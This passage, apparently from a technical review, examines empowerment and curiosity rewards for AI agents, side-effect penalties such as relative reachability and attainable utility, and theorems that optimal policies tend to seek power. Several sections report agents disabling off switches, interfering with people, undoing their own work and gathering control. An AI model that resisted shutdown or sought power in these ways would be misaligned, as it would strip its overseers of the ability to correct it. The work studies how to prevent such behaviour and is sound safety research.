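Counting an agent's options also doesn't measure well how much harm they could do. Amodei and colleagues imagine an agent with a button that cuts off electricity to a million houses. The agent can press it or not, so the button adds only 1 bit of empowerment. A dimmer with eight settings adds 3 bits, so an agent that had to choose between the two would stand by the dimmer. The houses would provide a million bits only if the agent could switch each one separately, had time to set all the switches, and could sense which houses had power.

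The size of the blackout gives the robot no reason to press the button, but its reason not to press it may be very weak. If nobody could restore the power, the robot would lose the 1 bit that the button gave it, the same as if it broke an ordinary light switch. It would lose more if its own charger depended on the same supply, but that extra loss would not depend on the million houses losing power.

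Amodei and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which someone writes down everything the agent does. The agent hardly affects anything, but each sequence of actions produces different notes. With four possible actions and ten steps, there are about a million sequences, so the notes give the agent 20 bits of empowerment if it can read them, compared with 1 bit from the blackout button.

*Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves a more general result. An agent that can set m independent switches has m bits of empowerment over them, even if the switches are irrelevant to anything it needs to know. The agent doesn't need an observer either. Belikov describes a robot that might learn to fill its own notebook with random symbols.

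An observer affects the robot's behavior only if the robot can get away from the observer. If only one office had a note-taker, the robot would have a reason to stay there. If the note-taker followed the robot everywhere, every place would offer the same number of distinguishable outcomes, so the reward would not guide the robot. Salge and colleagues call this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so knowing and powerful that nothing in the world stands out to them.

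Amodei and colleagues raised the button and the note-taker as problems for penalising empowerment, but they matter just as much for rewarding it. An agent can cause large side effects with little empowerment, and it can get a lot of empowerment from something harmless.

### What counts, and how far ahead

The formula leaves the designer to choose which results count as different and how many steps to look ahead. Either choice can change what the agent does.

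In an early experiment that Salge and colleagues describe, an agent shared a grid with a box. When the agent could push the box and sense where it was, empowerment was highest near the box. When the agent could push the box but not sense it, empowerment was the same everywhere, because the agent could still cause the same changes but couldn't tell them apart. When the box was too heavy to push, empowerment was lower near it, because the box was in the way.

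A vase could take any of these roles. If the robot's reward counts only its own location, a vase on the floor is an obstacle that the robot has a reason to get rid of. If the reward counts the vase's position and condition, the robot has a reason to stay near the vase and keep it available. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit in its formula, with a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future the agent seeks to control.

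Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, showed the effect of this choice with a simulated insect-like robot in an arena with a ball. When they counted all 42 measurements of the robot and the ball, the robot walked to the middle of the arena, away from the walls. When they counted only the ball's position, the robot walked to the ball. For a survival game, they counted only the items the agent carried. If they had also counted its health, hunger and thirst, the agent might have sought precise control over those too, including skills for making its own health worse.

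Empowerment also depends on how precisely sensors can tell outcomes apart. If positions can vary continuously and the sensors are perfect, the number of distinguishable outcomes has no limit. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out that noise in real sensors keeps the number finite. In simulation, one version of Ji and colleagues' method got high scores from tiny movements without learning to do anything meaningful. A robot that behaved this way would be useless, but it probably wouldn't do much damage.

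The number of steps, called the horizon, has equally large effects. With a horizon of one step, an agent in a small locked room can have as much empowerment as an agent in an open field, as long as no wall is right beside it. A key in that room adds to the agent's empowerment only if the horizon is long enough for the agent to pick it up, open the door and get out. In the 10-by-10 maze, an agent with a horizon of 100 steps could reach every cell from every other, so all positions had the same empowerment.

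A longer horizon can also keep a robot from breaking a vase. Suppose the vase breaks into five shards, and the robot can push each shard between two places. In each step, the robot can break the vase, push one shard, or wait.

| Steps ahead | Outcomes while the vase is whole | Outcomes once it is broken |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 26 |
| 6 | 33 | 32 |

With three steps, the robot can reach fewer outcomes from a whole vase than from a broken one, because it would have to spend a step breaking the vase. So it breaks the vase to have the shards ready. With six steps, it has time to break the vase and put the shards in any arrangement, and it can also leave the vase whole, the only outcome it would lose by breaking it now. This gives the robot a reason to wait, but the gain in empowerment is less than 0.05 bits, so a small reward for something else could outweigh it.

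### Staircases in a block world

The maze agents could change only their own position. In *Changing the Environment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani gave agents a three-dimensional world of earth blocks, inspired by Minecraft, that they could dig up and rebuild.

The standard agent had twelve actions. It could move in four directions, take or place a block in any of the six positions next to it, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. It could carry only one block at a time. Blocks stayed where the agent put them, even in mid-air, but an agent with nothing under it fell one level per turn.

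Twelve actions make about 15 quadrillion possible sequences of 15 steps, far too many to check. Instead, at each turn, the researchers sampled 1,000 random sequences for each action the agent was considering, starting from the state that action would produce. They counted the different locations where the agent ended up, ignoring everything else about the final states. The agent had a perfect model of how the world would respond. It took the action with the highest count, breaking ties at random.

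The first experiment compared three bodies in a world three blocks long, three wide and eight high, with earth in the bottom five layers. The agents started on the surface and had 1,000 turns.

An agent that couldn't climb mostly stayed where it was, because digging down would have trapped it in a hole with fewer places to go. The sampled sequences still included ones in which it dug down, so being able to reach the places underground added to its empowerment even if it never went there.

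Counting one-way trips can make a position look better than it is. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) notes that the sequences that produce a high value might include many with bad outcomes. An alternative measure, sustainable empowerment, counts only states from which the agent could return, so it would give the agent no credit for the pit.

An agent that could fly treated the blocks as obstacles. It dug down through the centre of the world and destroyed the blocks it dug up, which gave it more room to move. It often left the corner blocks in place, because removing them would have meant leaving the middle, where it already had plenty of options.

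The standard agent could climb one block at a time. It usually dug down first, then piled the blocks into something like a staircase to reach the upper levels. The hole often worked as a staircase too. In a typical run, its empowerment rose until about turn 700, and then it mostly stayed at the top. Its behaviour varied more than the other two agents' did, because many of its possible actions were about equally good.

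All three agents followed the same rule, so the difference in what they built came from their bodies. Each reshaped world was also tested with the other bodies, by swapping another agent into the builder's position and estimating its empowerment there. The climber's staircase gave the other two bodies fewer options than it gave the climber, though around turns 500 to 600 it happened to suit the flyer as well. The flyer's cleared space was bad for the other two. The non-climber changed very little. In its world, both other bodies would have had more empowerment than it did, but less than in the worlds they made themselves.

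An agent with the same body as the builder could use a staircase immediately, so the reshaping was not bad for everyone. But any benefit to others was accidental, because no agent took anyone else's needs into account. The comparison comes from typical runs in very small worlds, and the agents never had to live in each other's worlds. The comparison supports the idea that an empowerment drive tends to fit the surroundings to the agent's body, but it doesn't show how large this effect would be in a house.

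### Lava

In the next experiment, a strip of lava divided the world into a small part, where the agent started, and a larger part. The agent would die if it was next to lava in any of the six directions, and removing the wrong block would let the lava spread.

Nearly all the agents immediately took a block from a safe distance away, placed it over the middle of the lava as a bridge, and crossed. Nobody had told them to get to the other side, and they planned no further than their next action. Each step raised their empowerment on its own, because carrying a block gave an agent more options, and having a bridge gave it even more.

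In the last experiment, lava started in one corner and spread across the surface every five turns. At first it cut off so few places that the agent mostly ignored it. From about turn 10, the number of places the agent could reach began to fall, and it usually responded in one of three ways. Most often it placed a block at the level of the lava and stood on it, sometimes adding bridges to other blocks. Sometimes it dug a hole, covered the opening and dug a network of tunnels, avoiding breaks in the ceiling. It could also stop the lava with dams and trenches, often using blocks it had already moved for other reasons. The agent did not die in any of the roughly 50 runs.

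The researchers hadn't included a penalty for dying. A dead agent can't affect where it ends up. It has only one possible outcome, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, which is zero. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) extends this argument to any course of action that leaves an agent with fewer options later.

This caution protects only the agent's own options. When the flying agent destroyed a block, no action in this world could make a new one. But destroying blocks never reduced the places the agent could reach, so it didn't lower the agent's empowerment. It would have if the researchers had counted the arrangement of blocks as well as the agent's location. They suggest that sensors for nearby blocks could encourage agents to build a wider variety of structures.

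These experiments give mixed support to the argument's second premise, about changes nobody asked for. The climber and the flyer rebuilt most of a small world that was already usable, while the non-climber left it alone. The agents chose one action at a time, so they may not have followed the policy that earned the most reward. But the bridge and the staircases still show that an agent can cause a lot of change when it is rewarded only for being *able* to cause change.

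The dams also show that the drive can lead to interference, since the agent stopped a natural process, the flow of lava. Most people would want a robot to do that, but the agent would have had the same reason to stop a gardener from filling in its tunnels.

### Larger worlds

For years, researchers could compute empowerment only in small or simple settings. Keller and colleagues' poor results with many of the competency rewards are one sign of the difficulty. Other results were mixed. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) added an empowerment-like reward to the task reward in three MiniGrid mazes, with ten runs in each. In two mazes, the agent learned faster than one with only the task reward. In the third, where it had to find a key and unlock a door, there was no significant difference. This is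 a little surprising, since picking up keys is the standard example of what empowerment encourages.

Ji and colleagues made the calculation practical in larger settings by counting skills. They trained an agent to carry out many skills whose results a neural network could tell apart. They then estimated the empowerment of a state from the number of these skills available there, and trained a second policy to move to states with high estimates. They tested this on Crafter, a survival game where an agent can gather materials, make tools, eat, drink and fight. After a billion steps of practice without any task reward, the agent had learned to unlock seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements in each run. The best earlier method for exploring without a task reward reached about 5.5.

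The agent collected wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. It learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. Early in training, it also built a sort of house from plants and crafting tables as a defence against enemies. This example comes from a single training run, so it doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs. Another agent, which Ji and colleagues rewarded only for staying alive, learned to survive but didn't learn the more complex crafting.

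These results are consistent with those from the block worlds, where agents also built things and avoided death. Gathering resources is new, because the earlier agents could carry only one block. Ji and colleagues counted only what the agent was carrying, so its gathering is unsurprising. Counting something else might have produced less hoarding.

Ji and colleagues' experiment with a robotic gripper and three cubes is more relevant to a vase. In each training episode, the empowerment policy first moved the gripper behind the cubes and kept it there, within easy reach. The skills then knocked the cubes in different directions. They describe this as gathering empowerment and then spending it. When they trained the two policies separately, the gripper no longer reached the cubes consistently.

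So this agent had to use its options to learn what they were. Salge and colleagues' agents could skip this step because they had a perfect model of their world, which a real robot usually won't have. After training, a robot might hover next to a vase without touching it, but it may have broken several while learning what it could do with them.

Researchers have also begun to estimate empowerment for language models. A project listed by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, does this for models that play word games and browse the web. Higher empowerment correlated with better average task performance. The project uses empowerment only to evaluate agents, so it provides no evidence about how rewarding a language model for empowerment would affect its behaviour.

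### The controllable toy

A curious agent can get stuck watching static on a television. A reward for empowerment gives it little reason to watch, because it can't control the static, but it can still get stuck on something that responds perfectly to its actions. Belikov gives the example of a switch with many settings, which an agent might keep flipping because it is easy to manipulate and gives immediate, predictable results.

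Suppose a robot on a large open floor can step in four directions or stay put, and looks eight steps ahead. It can reach 145 cells, which gives it about 7.2 bits of empowerment. Now suppose the floor also has a panel of eight on-off switches that doesn't block the robot's movement. From the panel, the robot can flip some of the switches and use its remaining steps to walk away, so it can reach 11,520 combinations of switch settings and locations, or about 13.5 bits. If its reward counts the switches, no other position gives the robot a higher reward than standing at the panel.

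A robot rewarded for true empowerment could stand there all day without touching a switch, while one rewarded for the on-policy version would flip switches at random. Neither would seek out vases, and whether the flipping did any harm would depend on what the panel controlled.

Belikov suggests a limited energy supply. This could get the robot to leave the toy for a while, because its movements would become unreliable as its energy ran low, and its empowerment would fall. After recharging, it would have a reason to go straight back to the toy.

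Other agents could also make the toy less attractive by interfering with it, because the robot could no longer predict the effects of its own actions. Belikov warns that this wouldn't work if the other agents behaved very predictably, or if each agent settled into keeping a toy to itself. Until something interferes, the robot at the panel would lose about 6 bits for every step it spent elsewhere, and a reward for cleaning the rest of the building would have to make up for that loss.

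## How these drives fare against side-effect penalties

A designer who wants an agent to have one of these drives could try to limit the damage with a penalty for side effects. Researchers developed such penalties for agents with ordinary task rewards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form of a low-impact objective, in which the agent receives at each step

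r − β · d(s ; s′)

Here r is the task reward, s is the actual state of the world, s′ is the baseline, and d measures how far s is from s′. The weight β sets how heavily deviations are penalized. A robot that saves a moment by walking through a vase gains very little, so even a modest penalty makes it go around. A robot cooking an omelette has to break eggs, but the reward for the omelette can be large enough to outweigh the penalty. A strict ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette as well.

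The designer also has to choose the baseline and the measure of deviation. Some choices oppose a drive for control, and others push the agent in the same direction as the drive.

### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. It works well when only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt moved a dish of sushi one square after each of the agent's actions. If the dish reached the end of the belt, a customer ate it. The agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it could get there in the same number of steps whether or not it took the dish off the belt.

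With no penalty, the agent usually left the sushi alone. With a starting-state baseline and either of the two main deviation measures, it took the sushi off the belt, which stopped a customer from eating it. Eating is irreversible, and the penalty applied no matter who caused the change. The researchers tried eight values of the penalty weight β for each penalty and kept the best, so a poor choice of weight doesn't explain the result. The agent had no drive for influence or control, and it was the penalty, meant to make it cautious, that led it to interfere.

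The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for allowing it. But this baseline can lead an agent to undo its own work, which is called *offsetting*. In another test, the agent earned 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Under most of the penalties that were nonzero for moving the vase, the agent collected its points and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase was broken in the baseline. On the AI safety research podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan gave the example of an agent that cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed.

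*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise* baseline to prevent this. It compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, starting from the current state. The agent is penalized for a change only once, when it acts, so it has no reason to reverse the change later. The comparison also has to cover later steps, because some effects take time to appear. For example, a vase that an agent has just put on a conveyor belt is still whole one step later, even if it will eventually break.

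Even with this addition, the stepwise baseline can discourage an agent from preventing damage. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. One step later, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty.

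The 2020 paper therefore recommends running the baseline from the beginning again and preventing unwanted offsetting by rewarding the agent as long as the task stays completed. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* objects that a continuing reward gives the agent a new reason to avoid shutdown.

Doing nothing isn't always safe either. If a car will crash on a winding road unless the agent steers, the stepwise baseline includes the crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee on the seats. Amodei and colleagues similarly note that a robot could cause harm by suddenly stopping while carrying a heavy box.

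### Measuring lost and gained options

One way to measure deviation is by how hard it would be to return to the baseline. Any irreversible action makes returning impossible, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than for breaking one. In a test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the side. The agent can't restore the exact starting position after either move, because it ends up on the other side of the box. Krakovna and colleagues found that an agent with this penalty took the short route, whichever baseline they used.

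They proposed *relative reachability* instead, which considers every state the agent might want to reach:

d(s ; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max( R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 )

R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. Without discounting, it is the agent's highest probability of ever reaching y, and with discounting it also falls as the number of steps increases. The sum runs over all |S| states y. A box in a corner puts more states out of reach than a box at the side, so it gets a larger penalty.

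*Attainable utility* replaces the list of states with a list of other rewards the agent might have had:

d(s ; s′) = (1/n) Σ | Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s) |

Vᵢ is the most reward the agent could get from a state if its goal were the i-th of n other rewards, which can be random. If each of these gives 1 for reaching a particular state, the formula becomes relative reachability, except that attainable utility uses the absolute value and so penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Relative reachability, as first defined, penalizes only losses, though a designer could build a version that penalizes both.

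Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for becoming more capable because people may need to switch it off. An agent that has been shut down can't earn any reward, so one that is about to be shut down gains a great deal of ability by hiding or by disabling the switch. A penalty that counts only losses of ability does not discourage this.

### The vase and the key

Suppose a robot is in a room with four squares and a vase. A locked door leads to four more squares. The key hangs within the robot's reach, and a person is on the way to collect it. The state includes only the robot's position and whether the vase is broken, so there are 16 possible states (eight positions times two vase conditions).

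If the robot does nothing, the person takes the key, and the robot can still reach 8 states: four positions, each with the vase whole or broken. The table compares other choices with this inaction baseline. It assumes no discounting, enough time for the robot to reach any state open to it, and an attainable utility measure that uses 16 other rewards, one for each state.

| What the robot does | States it can reach | Empowerment | Relative reachability penalty | Attainable utility penalty |
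|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 3 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks the vase | 4 | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Takes the key | 16 | 4 bits | 0 | 0.5 |
| Takes the key and breaks the vase | 8 | 3 bits | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A drive for empowerment and both penalties discourage breaking the vase, but they differ on the key. Taking it gives the robot an extra bit of empowerment. Relative reachability doesn't penalize this because the robot hasn't lost anything, while attainable utility penalizes it by 0.5, twice as much as breaking the vase. That ranking makes sense because attainable utility is also supposed to keep the robot from gaining control, though it would be strange for a measure of damage alone.

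The result for the key depends on the baseline. Before the person arrives, the robot can reach all 16 states, because it could still take the key. With a starting-state baseline, a robot that lets the person have the key loses 8 of the 16 states and gets a penalty of 0.5 under either measure, while a robot that grabs the key gets no penalty. Both penalties then favour the same choice as empowerment, much as they did with the sushi.

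With the stepwise baseline, the penalty depends on timing. If the person is two steps away, the robot could wait one step and still take the key, so taking it now counts as almost no gain. Turner and colleagues ran into this problem with an agent that had two steps to disable its off switch. Suppose one of the other rewards gives 1 for every step the agent stays on. With their discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step and disabling the switch on the next is worth 249, so disabling it immediately incurs a penalty of only 1. They solved this by comparing what happens if the agent does nothing for several more steps.

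Neither penalty measures the loss to the person who wanted the key. Attainable utility penalizes the robot only for its own gain. If the robot already had a key of its own and dropped the person's key down a drain, it could reach the same states as before, and both penalties would be zero. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) argues that an assistant can reduce a bystander's influence in ways that neither penalty would detect. Filan asked Turner about this on AXRP, pointing out that people mind a broken vase because of what *they* can no longer do with it. Turner replied that a robot's possible actions are much easier to specify than a person's.

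### Five small tests

Turner and colleagues compared these choices in five gridworlds. One was the box test. In the other four, an agent could bump into a person pacing back and forth, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or stop a pallet on its way to a person. The researchers rewarded each agent for its task and recorded whether it caused the side effect.

The agent passed all five tests under the attainable utility penalty with the stepwise baseline and lookahead. Under relative reachability, with the inaction baseline and a penalty only for losses, the agent disabled the off switch and put the vase back. It also disabled the switch under a version of attainable utility that penalized only losses. Under attainable utility with a starting-state baseline, it stopped the pallet, which the agent with no penalty had left alone.

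Most of these differences come from the design choices rather than the choice between states and rewards. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized gains as well as losses. Using the inaction baseline, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents disabled the off switch when penalized only for losses, but not when penalized for all changes. They warn that penalizing gains can also keep an agent from making changes that people want.

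The other rewards were random, so none of them referred to boxes or people. Five were enough to prevent the side effect in the box test, though the researchers normally used 30. They attribute this to an agent's abilities tending to rise and fall together, since a stuck box hinders many different goals.

### Rewarding or penalising control

Krakovna and colleagues considered whether empowerment could make a separate penalty unnecessary, since it already rewards an agent for keeping its options. They concluded that maximising empowerment would encourage an agent to avoid irreversible side effects but also to interfere with others. They couldn't see how to define a measure based on empowerment without this incentive to interfere.

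A penalty only for falls in empowerment relative to the baseline would miss some damage. In the last row of the table, a robot that takes the key and breaks the vase loses four states and gains four others, so its empowerment is the same as if it had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts a vase on the belt in place of the sushi. Its empowerment could stay the same, so it would receive no penalty when the vase broke.

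Their verdict on maximising empowerment rests on argument, not experiment. But the 2020 paper tested a similar reward, for being able to complete possible future tasks, each of which was to reach a randomly chosen state. In the room with the key, this reward would be proportional to the number of states the robot could reach, so taking the key would raise it and breaking the vase would lower it.

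The researchers compared four versions of an agent. The first had only its task reward. The second was also rewarded for being able to return to the starting state, and the third had the reward for future tasks instead. The fourth got credit for a future task only if it could also have completed that task after doing nothing. The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per episode, including those in a puzzle where the agent had to collect two coins without trapping two boxes.

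| Added reward | Sushi taken | Vases broken | Boxes stuck in the box test | Boxes stuck in the coin puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks possible by default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward for future tasks protected the vase and the boxes but led the agent to take the sushi, as Krakovna and colleagues predicted for empowerment. A larger world would require estimating the reward with a neural network. When they did this, the agent took the sushi in 64% of episodes without the comparison and 5% with it, and both versions broke a vase in 12%.

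A reward of this kind can cause interference even in ordinary circumstances. The 2020 paper describes an agent in a state that will change permanently unless the agent intervenes. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent has a reason to prevent the change unless future tasks in the new state are at least 100 times as likely as tasks in the old one.

Krakovna and colleagues proved that the fourth version removes this incentive when each action has only one possible result. An agent with no task can then do no better than follow the baseline. In such environments, the fourth version creates the same incentives as relative reachability. But removing the incentive to interfere doesn't give the agent a reason not to. In the room, this reward is the same whether the robot takes the key or leaves it for the person. If the robot also has a drive for empowerment, that drive gives it a reason to take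 the key, and nothing offsets that reason.

Side-effect penalties and drives for control also have a common mathematical origin. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, consider a designer who gives an agent a rough goal now and the true goal later. If the designer reveals the true goal with probability p at each step, the agent should meanwhile maximise

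(1 − p) × (average reward now) + p × (average of the best it could do later)

Both averages are over the goals the designer might have. The second term makes the agent careful with vases, because the true goal may involve them, but it also rewards the agent for being in a strong position. The formula assumes that the agent can't influence when the designer reveals the true goal. Turner and colleagues warn that in a shared environment, an agent that maximises its own ability to pursue goals may prevent people from correcting it.

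*Penalising* empowerment instead is appealing because a cleaning robot shouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. In the room with the key, the penalty discourages the robot from taking the key. But it also gives it a reason to break the vase, as Amodei and colleagues warned, because that lowers its empowerment from 3 bits to 2.

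### A larger test

The gridworlds have only dozens of states, and exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test and concluded that both relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before they could handle large, changing worlds.

SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many live neighbours it has. An agent moves through the grid and earns reward for building grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. Small disturbances can spread into chaotic changes. Green cells don't affect the reward, so researchers measure side effects by how much the green patterns differ from what they would have been without the agent.

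Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility on four SafeLife tasks, using just one other reward. They let an agent act at random for 100,000 steps, then trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number, which served as the reward. Before the penalty began, the agent spent a million steps learning how well it could earn this reward. The table compares the penalized agent with one that had no penalty.

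| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, easy version | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build grey cells among more green ones | Lower | 63% |
| Build grey cells while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

Surprisingly, a penalty could improve performance on the task itself. Turner and colleagues suggest it may have guided the agent's learning, though they didn't establish this.

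They also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On two of the three tasks without randomly appearing cells, it prevented more side effects than attainable utility did, though the agent earned less task reward. On the fourth task, where cells appear at random, the agent with this penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward. Good results with a starting-state baseline can therefore fail to carry over to settings where something other than the agent changes the world.

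The results are limited to agents tested in the same environments they had trained in, and side effects tended to increase when training included more environments. When the penalty was weighted heavily enough, the agent stopped moving. The penalty also didn't apply while the agent was learning what it could do, so the agent was free to destroy green cells during that time.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that existing impact measures work only in fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, because they depend on observing the state of the world. SafeLife is more complex, with billions of states and an agent that sees only a window of 25 by 25 cells, but it is still a game on a grid. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), which covers AI agents that use software tools, observes that researchers have mostly looked for side effects when evaluating language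 models rather than when training them. It trained models on examples of what not to do, but none learned to ask for clarification when a request left the intended contact unclear.

### Combining a drive with a penalty

There seems to be no published experiment that gives an agent both one of these drives and an impact penalty. The closest work is a proposal by Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*. They train a network to give each state a score h that tends to rise over time when an agent acts at random. Vases break by accident much more often than they mend, so states with more broken vases get higher scores. The agent then receives

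r − β · max( h(s′) − h(s), 0 )

where s and s′ are the states before and after a step. Rahaman and colleagues mention that the reward r could include a bonus for exploration.

They also propose a curiosity reward, h(s) − h(s′), for reaching states that random behaviour rarely produces. A robot with this reward would lose points for breaking a vase and gain them for mending one. Here the drive and the penalty favour the same behaviour, because the drive rewards changes that are difficult, not just large. However, the formulas don't distinguish the agent's effects from other people's. A customer eating sushi also makes a permanent change, so the agent could have a reason to prevent it, as with the starting-state baseline.

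The room with the key allows a rough comparison between a penalty and a reward for empowerment. Suppose the robot gets a reward of w for each bit of empowerment at every step, with a discount factor of 0.95. Having the key forever adds one bit per step, which is worth 20w in total. Attainable utility with the inaction baseline subtracts 0.5β at every step, or 10β in total, so the robot leaves the key alone if β is more than 2w. The stepwise baseline subtracts 0.5β only once, so β has to be more than 40w. With relative reachability, no value of β makes the robot leave the key alone.

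A designer can't simply raise the penalty weight β to be safe. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer earn any of the other rewards. Above a certain β, the penalty for losing that ability was larger than the reward for reaching the goal, so the agent never finished its task.

Impact rewards conflict most directly with the penalties when damage is permanent. A robot with RIDE's reward earns a bonus for breaking a vase, and either penalty can outweigh that bonus. But in the earlier example, the robot earned much more by tipping a sturdy vase over and standing it up again. The robot can still reach all the same states afterward, so neither penalty applies unless it discounts states that take longer to reach. A penalty could therefore prevent the robot from breaking the vase without stopping it from repeatedly tipping it over.

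Curiosity raises a different problem, because some penalties weaken as the damage adds up. Suppose a robot learns something from each glass it breaks in a cupboard of ten. Each glass is either whole or broken, so there are 1,024 possible states. Breaking the first glass puts half of them out of reach, the second removes another quarter, and the third an eighth. With undiscounted relative reachability and the stepwise baseline, the penalty is therefore 0.5β for the first glass but less than 0.001β for the tenth, so it does little to deter the robot after the first few glasses. Rahaman and colleagues' measure doesn't weaken in this way, since its penalty for breaking a hundred vases is about a hundred times its penalty for breaking one.

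Competence drives should conflict least with penalties on lost options, because practice usually needs objects that still work. They may be harder to combine with penalties on gains. *Low impact agency* (2023) notes that preserving attainable utility gives an agent a reason not to improve itself or amass power, whereas a competence drive rewards getting better at things. The seriousness of this conflict depends on how the designer calculates ability. The formula assumes that the agent already acts as well as possible, so practising with its existing arm wouldn't incur a penalty, but fitting a longer one would.

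## Control as a built-in goal and power as a means

An agent may seek control even if nobody rewards it for control, as the robot did when it took the master key to get at the mop. To see what a built-in drive adds, we need to know roughly how far ordinary goals already lead towards power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and colleagues, contains the best-known theorems on this, which are about agents that follow the best possible policy for whatever reward they have.

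### Power as average success

Money helps with a wide range of goals, and being locked in a room gets in the way of most of them. Turner and colleagues therefore define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. They write their measure in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

R is a reward function drawn at random from some distribution, and R(s) is the reward for being in state s. V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward an agent could collect starting from s, and E is the average over the possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s, so its choices can't change that reward. The fraction in front converts the total into roughly a reward per step, so that POWER doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

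Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A robot switched off for good stays in one state and gets that state's reward at every step, which averages 1/2. A robot that can choose between two states and stay in the better one gets the higher of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With k states to choose from, the average is k/(k + 1). Attainable utility also uses the best an agent could do under other rewards, but it penalises changes in it.

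### Counting the rewards that favour shutdown

Suppose a robot starts at a loading dock. It can switch itself off for good, or go through a one-way door into a hall that connects to a kitchen and an office. Once inside, it can stay where it is or move to either of the other rooms in one step. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 per step, one each, to the four states (off, hall, kitchen and office).

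| Discount factor | Going inside is better | Switching off is better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 6 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, later rewards count enough that the robot goes to its best room and stays there. It chooses to be off only when "off" has the highest reward of all, which happens in 6 of the 24 cases. With 99 rooms instead of three, that would happen in 1% of cases. With a discount factor of 0.1, the robot's choice depends almost entirely on the reward at its next step, which is either "off" or the hall, and neither has an advantage.

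At least as many sets of rewards favour going inside as favour switching off, because each set that favours switching off can be paired with one that favours going inside. The pairing swaps the rewards for "off" and the hall. After the swap, the robot can stay in the hall and collect everything it would have received for being off.

Turner and colleagues prove this for any discount factor when there is a symmetry between the two actions, meaning that the futures that follow one include a relabelled copy of the futures that follow the other. By "most" rewards, they mean that at least as many rearrangements favour the action with more options as favour the other. In the same sense, states with more options tend to have more POWER. In the example, "off" has a POWER of 1/2 and the hall has 3/4.

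Few environments have exact copies of this kind. A second theorem applies more widely, but only to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. That average depends only on where they end up. In an example from Turner and colleagues, a Pac-Man player who turns left will meet a ghost and be stuck on the game-over screen. Other directions lead to thousands of other long-run outcomes, so turning left is the wrong choice for most rewards, including those unrelated to the game's usual score.

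The first theorem also bears on side effects. Turner and colleagues suggest that in a room with a vase, optimal policies tend not to break it immediately, because that would reduce the agent's options. But this is a tendency across rewards, and some rewards favor breaking the vase, like that of the robot that walked through one to deliver its box a little sooner.

The definition of POWER also doesn't make seeking it the best policy. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can go north to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or northeast to a state with a POWER of 2/3. Going north is best for only a third of rewards. The northern state gives access to everything the other one does and one more thing, so going north is a detour unless the agent wants that extra thing.

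These theorems are about optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends them to suboptimal decision-makers, provided that changing a setting can redirect them from one outcome to another. Training often meets this condition, since changing the reward produces an agent that behaves differently. Turner also proves that the tendency gets stronger as more power is at stake.

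### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

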